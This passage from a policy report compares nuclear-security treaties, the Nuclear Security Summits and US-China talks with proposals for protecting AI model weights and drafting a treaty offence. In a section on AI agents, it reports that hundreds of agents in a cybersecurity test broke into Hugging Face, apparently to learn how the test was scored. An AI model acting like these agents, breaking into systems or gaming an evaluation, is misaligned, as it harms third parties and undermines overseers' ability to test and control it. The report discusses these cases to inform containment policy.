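The duty to extradite or prosecute mattered little in these cases, since police caught the smugglers in the country where they committed the crime. No well-known nuclear smuggling case has depended on a country trying a suspect whose only connection to it was being there. The agreements had more influence through national law. Takeshi Ebisawa, whom American prosecutors describe as a leader in Japan's yakuza crime syndicates, pleaded guilty in New York in January 2025 to trafficking uranium and plutonium from Myanmar. Congress had passed the relevant statute in 1982 to carry out the 1980 convention, and widened it in 2015 to carry out the two later texts.

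### The Google engineer and other thefts of secrets

The leading criminal case over stolen AI technology shows how existing law would treat the theft of model weights. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of those chips work together. Ding had also founded a company in China that proposed to train large models.

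In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage, each carrying up to 15 years, and seven of stealing trade secrets, each carrying up to 10. Both sets of counts covered the same conduct, but espionage also requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge had ruled earlier that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News. But on 20 August he threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence of what Ding intended. He noted that nothing at the trial had linked Ding's colleagues in China to the Chinese government (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

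On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts his fine at $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500. Ding is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

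Other people who stole technology have received longer sentences. Chenguang Gong copied more than 3,600 files from a company that made missile-detection technology and got 46 months for one count of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice.

The case of Peter Williams, an executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, is a closer match for stolen weights. Williams stole eight "zero-day exploits", which are ways to break into software through flaws that nobody has yet fixed. Whoever obtains an exploit can use it straight away, whereas Google's blueprints only help someone who can build a supercomputer. The US Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) announced sanctions over the theft on a Russian broker that sells such tools to customers including the Russian state. Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions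 on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026) reports that Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of trade-secret theft. The same charge would apply to stealing a recipe, although exploits are more like weapons.

American trade-secret law has two gaps that matter for AI model weights. Prosecutors must prove that the thief intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, which is hard when an employee publishes a model on principle. And information that everyone can download is no longer secret, so the law offers little against people who later obtain a leaked copy.

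Computer-crime law has a different gap. It punishes people who enter a system without permission, but in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the US Supreme Court held that the main federal statute does not cover people who misuse information they were allowed to access. An employee with access to a model's weights might therefore not break that law by copying them, though an outside hacker would.

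The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, would spread computer-crime law to more countries. Its members must outlaw unauthorised access to computers, interference with data and the supply of tools for such crimes. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, and the United States did not sign at the ceremony. Its duty to prosecute is narrower than the one in the nuclear terrorism conventions. A state that refuses extradition only because the suspect is one of its nationals must take the case to its own prosecutors, but it can choose whether to claim jurisdiction over a foreign suspect.

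### A draft offence for model weights

A treaty offence could borrow from the nuclear texts. One possible wording is:

A person commits an offence by intentionally and without lawful authority:

- (a) copying or taking the protected weights of a listed model;
- (b) publishing those weights or passing them on;
- (c) obtaining or keeping them while knowing, or deliberately avoiding finding out, that someone took them unlawfully; or
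- (d) using any AI model to prepare or carry out an attack intended to cause death, serious injury or major damage to essential services.

A "listed model" would be one that a national authority has publicly listed because tests show it could substantially help someone kill many people or disable essential services. Weights would be "protected" until their owner lawfully published them. It would also be a crime to attempt, organise or knowingly help with an offence, as it is under the nuclear agreements. Security testers would be exempt if they copied no more than they needed to prove a flaw and promptly reported it to the owner.

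Part (a) follows the theft clause of the 1980 convention, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the thief wanted to hurt anyone or help a foreign government. Ding's lawyers argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)), but that would be no defence to part (a). Part (d) follows the nuclear terrorism convention and also covers open-weight models, because the crime is the planned attack, not possession of the model.

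An employee who publishes the weights on principle would be guilty under (a) and (b). The nuclear terrorism convention likewise rejects political and ideological excuses. An employee who wants to expose a danger can still send a regulator the test results without the weights. A judge could give a shorter sentence to someone who acted from an honest motive.

An owner who lawfully releases the weights commits no offence under the draft, and neither does anyone who downloads them. If national law forbids publishing a listed model, the owner has no lawful authority to release it and (b) applies. The draft would therefore not stop a developer in a country without such a ban from releasing the weights, and it cannot replace the red line on release that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

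Leaks are harder to handle. When Meta's model leaked in 2023, people who downloaded it knew that Meta had not published it. If it had been a listed model, all of them, including curious students, would have broken (c), and no prosecutor could have charged them all. A better rule might give people a month to delete the file after a public warning and punish only those who kept or shared it.

Security researchers with the owner's permission have lawful authority, while those without it would depend on the exemption. The start-up Cathedral, whose agents entered Anthropic's business systems in October 2026, would probably not have committed the draft offence, because by Anthropic's account the agents never reached the weights and nothing suggests Cathedral was seeking them. Ordinary computer-crime law could still apply to the intrusion, which is a sensible division because a treaty about dangerous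 models should not replace every law on hacking.

Under (c), a buyer who does not know that the weights are stolen is innocent, but not one who pays an anonymous seller for a model as strong as a leading company's unreleased one and deliberately avoids asking where it came from. The two will be hard to tell apart, because a thief can retrain a model slightly and sell it under another name. Punishing mere carelessness would catch more dishonest buyers, but also hospitals and small firms that could not have detected the fraud. The draft could instead require an innocent buyer to delete the weights once an authority shows they were stolen.

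The draft works least well when an AI agent breaks in without being instructed to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. An investigation by the independent evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 700 agents joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. If such agents copied a listed model's weights, it would be an offence only if a person had intended the theft, but their developer would not have wanted it and the agents themselves cannot stand trial.

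The offence could be extended to developers who know a break-in is likely, just as the Amendment covers saboteurs who know serious harm is likely. This would help a little, since it would cover a company that kept running the same test after a first break-in, but it probably wouldn't cover the first break-in. A duty to contain agents, with fines for companies that neglect it, suits the problem better because nobody has to prove intent. Civil courts can also act. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

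### What a new treaty would add

A treaty would be most useful when the thief has gone to a country that has no extradition agreement with the one they left, or that does not treat the act as a crime. It would also cover leakers and people who knowingly buy what was stolen, whom trade-secret law may miss.

Some less noticed duties in the nuclear agreements might matter more for AI. Members of the nuclear terrorism convention must name contacts whom other states can reach at any hour and notify the states concerned of an offence without delay. The 1980 convention requires members to help recover stolen nuclear material. For AI, the equivalent would be a duty to make hosting companies delete stolen copies of model weights before they spread.

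A treaty could leave the list of models it covers to national authorities, who could add a model in a day and remove it once equally capable ones were available to everyone. This would address the main argument against a treaty, which is that open-weight models could match a listed one long before governments finished negotiating. Members would also have to recognise each other's lists.

Until a treaty exists, the countries with leading developers could create the same offence in their own laws and add it to their extradition agreements. This would cover most of the places where someone could steal the weights, but a thief could still hide in most other countries.

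### Criminals who are willing to die or hide

Criminal law can deter the insiders and smugglers that an attack with stolen material usually needs. Critics often object that prison does not frighten an attacker who expects to die, which is true, but the smugglers in Georgia and Moldova wanted money, and an employee with a mortgage or a broker with a business has much more to lose than a suicide bomber.

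The law also lets police arrest a group while it is still looking for material, because possession with intent, attempts and knowing help are all crimes. Police can do this even if the group's members are willing to die.

People who hide are a bigger problem. Extradition requires a name and an address, and a careful hacker may leave neither. If police caught one thief in five and each served a year, as Ding may, the average prison time per theft would be about ten weeks. Someone offered a million dollars for a set of weights might accept that risk. Doubling either the sentence or the share of thieves caught would double the average, but criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. For weights, that chance depends mostly on the developer's access records and its limits on outgoing data, because police cannot look for a thief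 until someone notices the theft.

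## The Nuclear Security Summits and voluntary pledges

Treaties such as the 2005 Amendment can take many years to enter into force. The Nuclear Security Summits were meant to work faster by relying on pledges instead of treaties. Governments chose their own pledges, and their leaders met again two years later to report on them.

### How the summits worked

The four summits took place in Washington in April 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Forty-seven countries attended the first, and 53 took part overall. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly 2018) describes what each country did. The study was written for the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, and includes an essay by Laura Holgate, the chief American negotiator.

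Holgate explains that earlier programmes had done much of the easier work. The remaining steps, such as closing a facility or giving up a technology that scientists were used to, were often expensive or unpopular and needed a decision from national leaders. The organisers therefore wanted presidents and prime ministers to attend in person.

The leaders also kept the subject narrow. They discussed how to secure nuclear material and, later, the radioactive sources used in medicine and industry. They left disarmament and the right to nuclear energy to the UN meetings where governments had argued about them for decades.

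Between summits, senior officials known as "sherpas" negotiated the texts. Each summit ended with a communiqué that every government present had to accept, so it was full of caveats. Countries could also make their own pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts", without anyone else's consent. In 2010, 29 countries made more than 50 of these pledges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Canada, Chile and Ukraine promised to give up their highly enriched uranium, and Mexico promised to convert its research reactor to a fuel that cannot be used in a bomb.

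Starting in 2012, a group of countries could issue a joint statement, called a "gift basket," promising to do more than the other participants would accept on an issue such as disloyal employees. Each of the last three summits produced between 12 and 14 of these statements.

### What governments promised and did

Countries made more than 935 pledges over the four summits, an average of 18 per country. More than 30 countries updated their laws or regulations, about 28 hosted or invited foreign experts to review their security, and 15 improved physical protection or acquired security equipment.

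President Obama told the last summit that countries had removed or disposed of 3.8 tons of nuclear material, enough for more than 150 bombs. That is only about 0.2 per cent of the world's stock of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. But much of it came from civilian research sites, where protection tended to be weaker than at weapons storage sites.

By 2018 only 22 countries had weapons-usable material on their territory, down from more than 50 at the peak. The summit years account for at most half of that fall. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that got rid of their last highly enriched uranium between December 2010 and August 2017, three of them after the final summit. South America, Southeast Asia, and Central and Eastern Europe now have none.

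Donors also increased their voluntary contributions to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear security fund, from €18 million in 2011 to €47.5 million in 2016. The agency's regular budget for this work rose only from €4.1 million to €5.4 million over the same period, so about nine-tenths of the money in 2016 was voluntary.

It is harder to say how many pledges governments kept. The Arms Control Association's *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits*, a press release for the 2018 study, credits countries with more than 935 "actions", but the study counts 935 commitments. The study relies mainly on governments' reports of their own progress. Governments had rejected a common form for these reports before the 2012 summit. Algeria's entry, for instance, lists both meetings it hosted and a commitment to use only low-enriched uranium. The study separates finished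 from unfinished work where possible, but does not track whether countries carried out the gift baskets they signed.

### Turning guidance into regulation

The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes non-binding guidance on protecting nuclear material. At The Hague in 2014, a group of countries made a joint pledge, known as a gift basket, to write the intent of the main guidance into their own regulations. The pledge was voluntary, but once a country adopted the regulations, the companies that ran its nuclear sites had to follow them.

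The Agency then published the pledge as an official circular, INFCIRC/869, so that countries outside the summits could join. India and China joined in 2016, and the total reached 36. Holgate calls it one of the most powerful gift baskets, but reports that diplomats had little success afterwards persuading other important countries to sign.

The method avoids the long wait for a treaty, but it has no inspectors, and each government decides how much of the guidance to copy. A government can also weaken its regulations later without breaking a treaty.

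### How much would have happened anyway?

The United States was removing uranium from foreign reactors long before 2010. Five of the 14 newly cleared countries (Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan) did not take part in the summits. The summits may have helped these five indirectly by bringing the removal programmes more money or attention, but the countries had not made a pledge in front of other leaders.

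The dates suggest that the summits had some effect. Mexico and Ukraine gave up the last of their highly enriched uranium in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit, and Argentina did so in April 2016, the month the last summit ended. If the 14 dates had fallen at random, we would expect fewer than one in a summit month. The deadline may only have sped up work already under way, but removing bomb material even a few months early is useful.

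The pace of ratification before and after 2010 gives a rough estimate of the summits' effect on the Amendment. It gained 34 ratifications between September 2005 and March 2010, or about seven and a half a year. At that pace it would have reached the 101 it needed in 2019, three years later than it did. This probably understates the effect, because the keenest countries tend to ratify first, so the pace would have slowed. However, 52 of the 82 countries that ratified between April 2010 and mid-2018 were not summit participants.

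The rate of peer reviews changed much less. The Agency's teams of foreign experts carried out 27 between 2010 and 2016, or nearly four a year, compared with about three and a half a year from 1996 to 2009. A leader who removes uranium can announce that a danger is gone, whereas a review may produce a list of faults.

### Who and what the summits left out

The organisers thought that a meeting of nearly 200 leaders would be too unwieldy to achieve much. They invited countries from different regions and with different views on nuclear weapons, so that other countries would be more likely to accept the results. Many countries still resented being excluded. The 53 participants did not include Belarus, Iran or North Korea, all of which have weapons-usable material.

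The larger gap was military material, which the summits did not address, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* notes. Most of the world's weapons-usable material is in military programmes. Governments with nuclear weapons do not want outsiders to know how they guard them, and governments without nuclear weapons had trouble agreeing on what to ask for. Holgate suggests that the United States, Britain and France could start by telling other countries more about how they protect their weapons material.

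Even for civil material, the summits set no common standard and sent no inspectors. A plan to recognise whole regions as free of highly enriched uranium failed in 2016 because some countries wanted to keep the option of using it in naval reactors.

Russia stayed away from the last summit, soon after ending most of its nuclear security work with the United States. Holgate writes that Russia then tried to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits.

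### After 2016

A week before the final summit, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Cooperation After Summits at Risk* (2016) warned that governments might stop making regular pledges. Leaders had grown tired of the summits. They handed the work to five existing organisations and initiatives, including the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency, with an action plan for each, and set up a Contact Group of senior officials to keep the work going.

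Less than two years later, Holgate found that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) reports that the Contact Group went dormant during the pandemic. Only two countries have given up all their weapons-usable material since 2016. In 2024, ministers at the Agency's nuclear security conference failed for the first time to agree on a declaration.

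The most systematic record of the decline is the Nuclear Security Index of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that Sam Nunn co-founded. Since 2012, NTI has scored countries on their laws, practices and international commitments, using public information that governments can check. Like the 1540 Committee's matrix, the index measures written rules better than how well guards do their jobs. NTI also campaigns for stronger nuclear security, and both Holgate and Neakrase have worked there.

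The NTI index covers 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material. Their median score fell by 2.5 points between 2020 and 2023, the first fall since the index began. Eight of the 22 had increased their stocks. The index also rates political instability and criminal activity, which worsened in 12 of the countries, so part of the fall may reflect those risks rather than weaker security.

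In the latest edition, from September 2026, NTI (2026) reports sharp declines in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material. Both have suspended international cooperation, and Russia is producing more material. The American score fell further than any country's ever has between editions, mainly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has become less independent of the government. That loss of independence is also a problem for the 2014 pledge, which relies on national regulators to make the guidance binding.

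Many countries still lack basic protections. Of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities, only 26 require employees to report suspicious behaviour and 12 require annual cybersecurity assessments, according to NTI (2026). In 2006, the United States and Russia founded a forum for preventing nuclear terrorism. It grew to 89 countries but paused after the invasion of Ukraine. Its replacement has 63 members and does not include Russia, China or India.

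The end of the summits does not explain all of this. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine took up leaders' attention, and NTI (2025) notes that the remaining risks are harder to eliminate for good. A country only has to ship out its last research fuel once, but it has to guard a working plutonium plant every day. Some countries have kept improving. The median score of countries in the Global South without weapons-usable material rose by 3.5 points between 2020 and 2023, according to NTI's *Build an Inclusive Narrative about the Importance of Nuclear Security*. In 2026 NTI named 12 countries as driving progress.

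### The AI summits

Governments have held four summits on AI, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Like the nuclear summits, they brought leaders together and produced joint declarations, but they differ in most other ways.

| | Nuclear summits | AI summits |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Securing nuclear and radioactive material throughout | Mainly the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley, mainly its benefits and wider access by New Delhi |
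| Interval | About two years | Six to twelve months |
| Guests | About 50 governments | 28 governments and the EU at Bletchley, many more later, and AI companies |
| Specific safety pledges | Mostly from governments | Mostly from companies |
| National progress reports | From nearly every participant | No regular system |

The AI summits probably suffered most from their changing subject. Negotiators at the nuclear summits could return to the same promises every two years, whereas each host of an AI summit largely chose its own theme. At Bletchley, the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. In Paris fifteen months later, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

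Of the AI summits, Seoul came closest to the nuclear model. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks from their models they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. The deadline was the Paris AI summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the week or so before it, much as Mexico and Ukraine had finished removing their uranium in time for the 2012 nuclear summit in Seoul. Four more companies joined the pledge later. In March 2025, METR counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a framework.

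A published framework can still be poor, as the gaps that the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 show. The companies in Seoul also promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, but the pledge set no standard, so a company that spent slightly more than the year before could reasonably say it had kept its word.

### The Paris Call

In November 2026, about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers joined talks in Paris, some of them online. President Macron said they supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers (Open Magazine, *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, 2026).

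The written result was the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It was much weaker than a good "gift basket", the name for a joint pledge by a group of states at the nuclear summits. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised ways to shut their models down, and that the French safety group CeSIA called the text weak. The signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate", and set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

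Mexico's 2010 promise was easier to judge than the Paris Call's pledge on outside testing, since anyone could later ask whether the reactor still used highly enriched uranium. A company that signed the Paris Call can decide for itself that outside testing is not appropriate.

The Call does have one advantage over the nuclear pledges. According to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), no state, company or international organisation can manage these risks alone, and companies signed alongside governments. Three leading American companies could therefore take part even though their government did not.

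### Gift baskets for AI

A useful AI gift basket would state what each member will do, by when, and who will check. Four possible pledges follow.

| Pledge | Who could check, and how | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Within a year, developers protect the unreleased weights of their most capable models to RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop terrorist groups | Testers from another member's AI institute try to steal a dummy file kept under the same protection | Undeclared copies, and attackers better than the testers |
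| Every year, members count the advanced chips in large data centres and publish how many are missing | Inspectors from two other members visit sites chosen at random, without notice | Small servers |
| Cloud companies identify any customer who rents eight or more advanced chips | Government testers apply under false names, and publish how many got through | Front companies with genuine papers |
| Members report any theft of weights to each other within three days | A joint office runs unannounced drills and investigates leaks | Thefts that nobody noticed |

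The dummy file addresses a problem in the Nunn–Lugar programme, where helpers could learn secrets. The developer would make a file of random numbers as large as the real weights and store it on similar servers behind the same controls. Testers could then try to copy it without accessing the real weights. They would still learn something about the network, so the developer should be able to choose among several approved teams.

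Chip inspectors would not need to visit every data centre. If one site in ten kept false records, and inspectors could recognise them, visits to 30 randomly chosen sites would catch at least one such site about 96 per cent of the time. If only one site in a hundred kept false records, 30 visits would miss them all about three-quarters of the time, so sampling is better at finding a widespread problem than a single careful smuggler.

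The customer check is the most relevant to small terrorist groups, which need only a few chips. It is also the one companies would dislike most, because their customers could move to a cheaper provider with no such rule. The basket would work better if several large providers joined on the same day.

If ten countries secure their model weights, those weights are safer whatever an eleventh country does. But a joint promise not to publish dangerous models can be undermined if one capable country outside the agreement publishes one. A gift basket on open release could still require developers to test a model for biological and hacking abilities before releasing it, and to share the results with other members.

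Members should also write the standard into their own law before the next summit, copying the step that made the 2014 nuclear pledge firmer. A company may drop a voluntary promise after a bad year or a change of chief executive, and officials may forget a previous government's promise. A legal duty at least gives a regulator a reason to keep asking whether it is being met. An outside organisation could also publish annual scores, as NTI does for nuclear security. The Future of Life Institute already grades AI companies, and a similar index for governments could show which had kept their pledges, provided it used the results of the tests and inspections rather than just counting laws.

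Without the United States and China, a pledge on model weights would leave out most of the leading developers, unless companies signed for themselves. It should therefore stay open to latecomers, like the 2014 nuclear pledge, which China and India joined two years later.

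## Do the United States and China share enough of an interest?

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that rival powers such as the United States and China will cooperate against terrorists. There is some precedent in nuclear security. China voted for Resolution 1540, accepted American help with a training centre and joined the 2014 pledge on national regulations. In 2026 the two governments also began talking about AI.

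### The talks of 2026

The United States and China had last held AI talks in May 2024, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Later that year they agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, and then did not formally discuss the risks of AI for two years.

President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an AI dialogue between their governments, but did not say what it would cover. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would look for best practices to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors.

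Officials held the first session of the dialogue during trade negotiations in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, which is part of the two countries' arrangements for trade talks, according to China's Ministry of Commerce.

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, each government published a list of results. The Chinese list, given in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, a further exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Lonergan (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the American list, which calls AI "super intelligence", in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

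Neither entry mentions non-state actors. The closest phrase, about jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI", is in China's account of the presidents' meeting, which Lonergan also quotes. In these texts the governments promise to talk and to communicate about incidents, but not to keep models from terrorists.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned their interests "will not always coincide".

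Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not record Trump's answer. The next day Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account does not mention military AI. A week later, neither side had explained how such an understanding would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even a firm agreement of this kind would do nothing about terrorists, because it would restrain only armies.

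It is unclear whether the dialogue met again in November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance it, but China's account of the summit does not mention a session. On 24 November Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next session as due that month. If officials did meet, Bessent's speech is the best public guide to the agenda.

The incident channel is also vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not identify who would staff it or explain what would happen after an alert.

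### The case for a narrow exchange

Unofficial talks started much earlier. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have brought American and Chinese experts together to discuss AI and national security, including the danger from non-state actors. They have also compiled a glossary, which is important because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a promise about "AI safety" could concern accidents, terrorists or threats to the state.

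Two of the Tsinghua centre's scholars published proposals shortly before the May summit. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, counted the spread of cyber and biological attack abilities to non-state actors among the most pressing risks. She called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommended technical exchanges on testing, joint or parallel exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents. Sun Chenghao listed terrorist misuse among the risks that the two countries could assess together. Neither was speaking for the Chinese government, but some Chinese experts evidently share the American concern.

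In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander also argued for a narrow technical exchange. It would let engineers compare ways of testing a model's knowledge of pathogens without first settling who may buy which chips. It also fits what the two governments will accept. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Despite this disagreement, the two governments have agreed to talk to each other.

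Lonergan expects only limited results from such talks. The September arrangements do not restrain either country's AI work, and nobody enforces or verifies them. Lonergan calls them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce the risk of accidental conflict by making rivals more transparent to each other. That aim is worthwhile, but a hotline does not prevent the theft of model weights.

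### When a shared interest is enough

Whether a shared interest leads to action depends on what a country gains by acting alone. Each country benefits from guarding its unreleased model weights whatever the other does, so neither government needs an agreement to do it.

Withholding dangerous open-weight models is different. Suppose a country gains 12 points, in sales and influence, by publishing its strongest models. Suppose also that once either country publishes, terrorists can download the models, and the expected harm to each country is 20 points. In the table, the American result comes first.

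| | China withholds | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| United States withholds | 0, 0 | −20, −8 |
| United States publishes | −8, −20 | −8, −8 |

If both countries publish, neither wants to stop alone, because its result would fall from −8 to −20. If both withhold, neither wants to start publishing, because its result would fall from 0 to −8. An agreement could therefore move them from −8 each to 0 each, and both would then have a reason to keep it. Each could also easily see whether the other was complying, since a model that anyone can download is hard to publish in secret.

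All of this depends on the 20 points of harm. If China expected only 10 points of harm to itself, it would do better by publishing no matter what the United States did, and more trust would not change that. The same is true of the United States. So the governments need to agree roughly on how dangerous a model is before either will give up much to contain it. Shared tests could help. If testers in both countries found that a model let amateurs grow a dangerous pathogen, the two governments' estimates of the harm would probably move closer together.

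The example leaves out other countries, any of which could spoil the agreement if one of its developers published a comparable model.

### Controls that look aimed at the other side

The United States cannot convincingly present its chip controls to China as a measure against terrorism, because China is their main target. The American rule on renting chips remotely took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Disputes over chips and export controls remained open after the meeting (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). On 6 November Chinese officials had already expressed "serious concern" to Bessent about recent economic restrictions (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative*, 2026). On 16 November, when a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries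 on AI supply chains, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to ideological dividing lines and closed, exclusive groups, according to China News Service.

American officials are just as suspicious of China. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Bessent said in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. An official who holds these views will hesitate to tell Chinese counterparts how American laboratories protect their model weights.

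The two countries also have different stakes in open-weight models. Because China's leading models are mostly open-weight, a neutrally worded limit on publishing model weights would mainly affect Chinese companies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May that security should not become an all-purpose justification for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Cai added that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone.

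Leaving chips out of an agreement would avoid part of the conflict between the two countries' interests. A joint chip register would do little against a group that needs only eight chips, and Chinese officials would reasonably suspect that the United States wanted the records to catch smugglers supplying China. The publication of models is harder to leave out, but the governments' positions on it may be converging. Both moved in 2026 towards controlling exports of their strongest models. They could begin by promising to test models before publication, with each government deciding what to do about the results. Abiri similarly proposes that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system.

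### Groups that governments favour

Rivals may disagree about which groups are dangerous. In the 1980s the United States and China both armed Afghan fighters against the Soviet Union, and the CIA later tried to buy back the anti-aircraft missiles it had supplied. By May 2026, according to Axios, the State Department had sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. Iran is a state, but a company could supply an armed group in the same way, and the company's government might not try hard to stop it.

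The governments may also mean different things by misuse. Lonergan notes that China views AI partly in terms of the ruling party's security. Chinese officials might want an agreement to cover dissidents who use AI to get around censorship, which American officials would presumably refuse. The agreement could avoid much of this dispute by naming acts, such as preparing a biological attack, instead of groups.

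Governments that arm favoured groups have usually given them rifles and missiles rather than nuclear or biological weapons. A group can turn on its sponsor, and an epidemic can spread to the sponsor's population. Giving a group the weights of a model that helps with pathogens carries the same risks, and the group could also pass on as many copies as it liked.

This reply is less convincing for hacking, because governments hack too and may not mind when criminals attack a rival. The United States and China therefore have a stronger shared interest in keeping terrorists from getting help with biological weapons than in keeping hacking tools from them.

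### A less vivid danger

Stolen AI model weights are harder to picture than the stolen Soviet warhead that members of Congress could easily imagine in 1991, and no terrorist group is publicly known to have used stolen weights to kill large numbers of people. Leaders who have to choose between preventing a possible attack and keeping a lead in AI may choose to keep the lead.

The danger has become more concrete, though. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy research body in Beijing, cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how quickly the risks were growing. It argued that only China and the United States could bring other countries into an effective system for governing AI. The break-ins by AI agents later that year gave officials real accidents to discuss.

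Those accidents are evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, which is a different problem from terrorism. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen and Bessent's account of the meeting both emphasised human control, so the two governments might cooperate on runaway agents sooner than on keeping AI from terrorists. That would still help against terrorism, because the same tests can show whether a model is good at hacking, whether a terrorist is directing it or it is acting on its own.

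### What Washington and Moscow managed

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while they were enemies. They completed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, during the Vietnam War. In 1977 Moscow told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites found the site, both governments put pressure on South Africa, and the test did not take place.

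Later cooperation also survived crises. The Nunn–Lugar programme and the uranium purchase continued through the Kosovo war in 1999 and Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. Most of the security work in Russia ended only after Russia was able to fund the work itself and had annexed Crimea.

US warnings to Russia about terrorists have had mixed results. In December 2017 President Putin thanked Trump for CIA information that helped prevent an attack in St Petersburg, although relations were poor. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists might attack a crowd in Moscow. Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city. A government can warn a rival it distrusts, but the rival may ignore the warning because it distrusts the sender.

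China differs from Russia in the 1990s in ways that mostly make cooperation harder. It is rich, so the United States cannot buy access to its laboratories as it did to many Russian sites. Much of the secret work in those laboratories also has commercial value.

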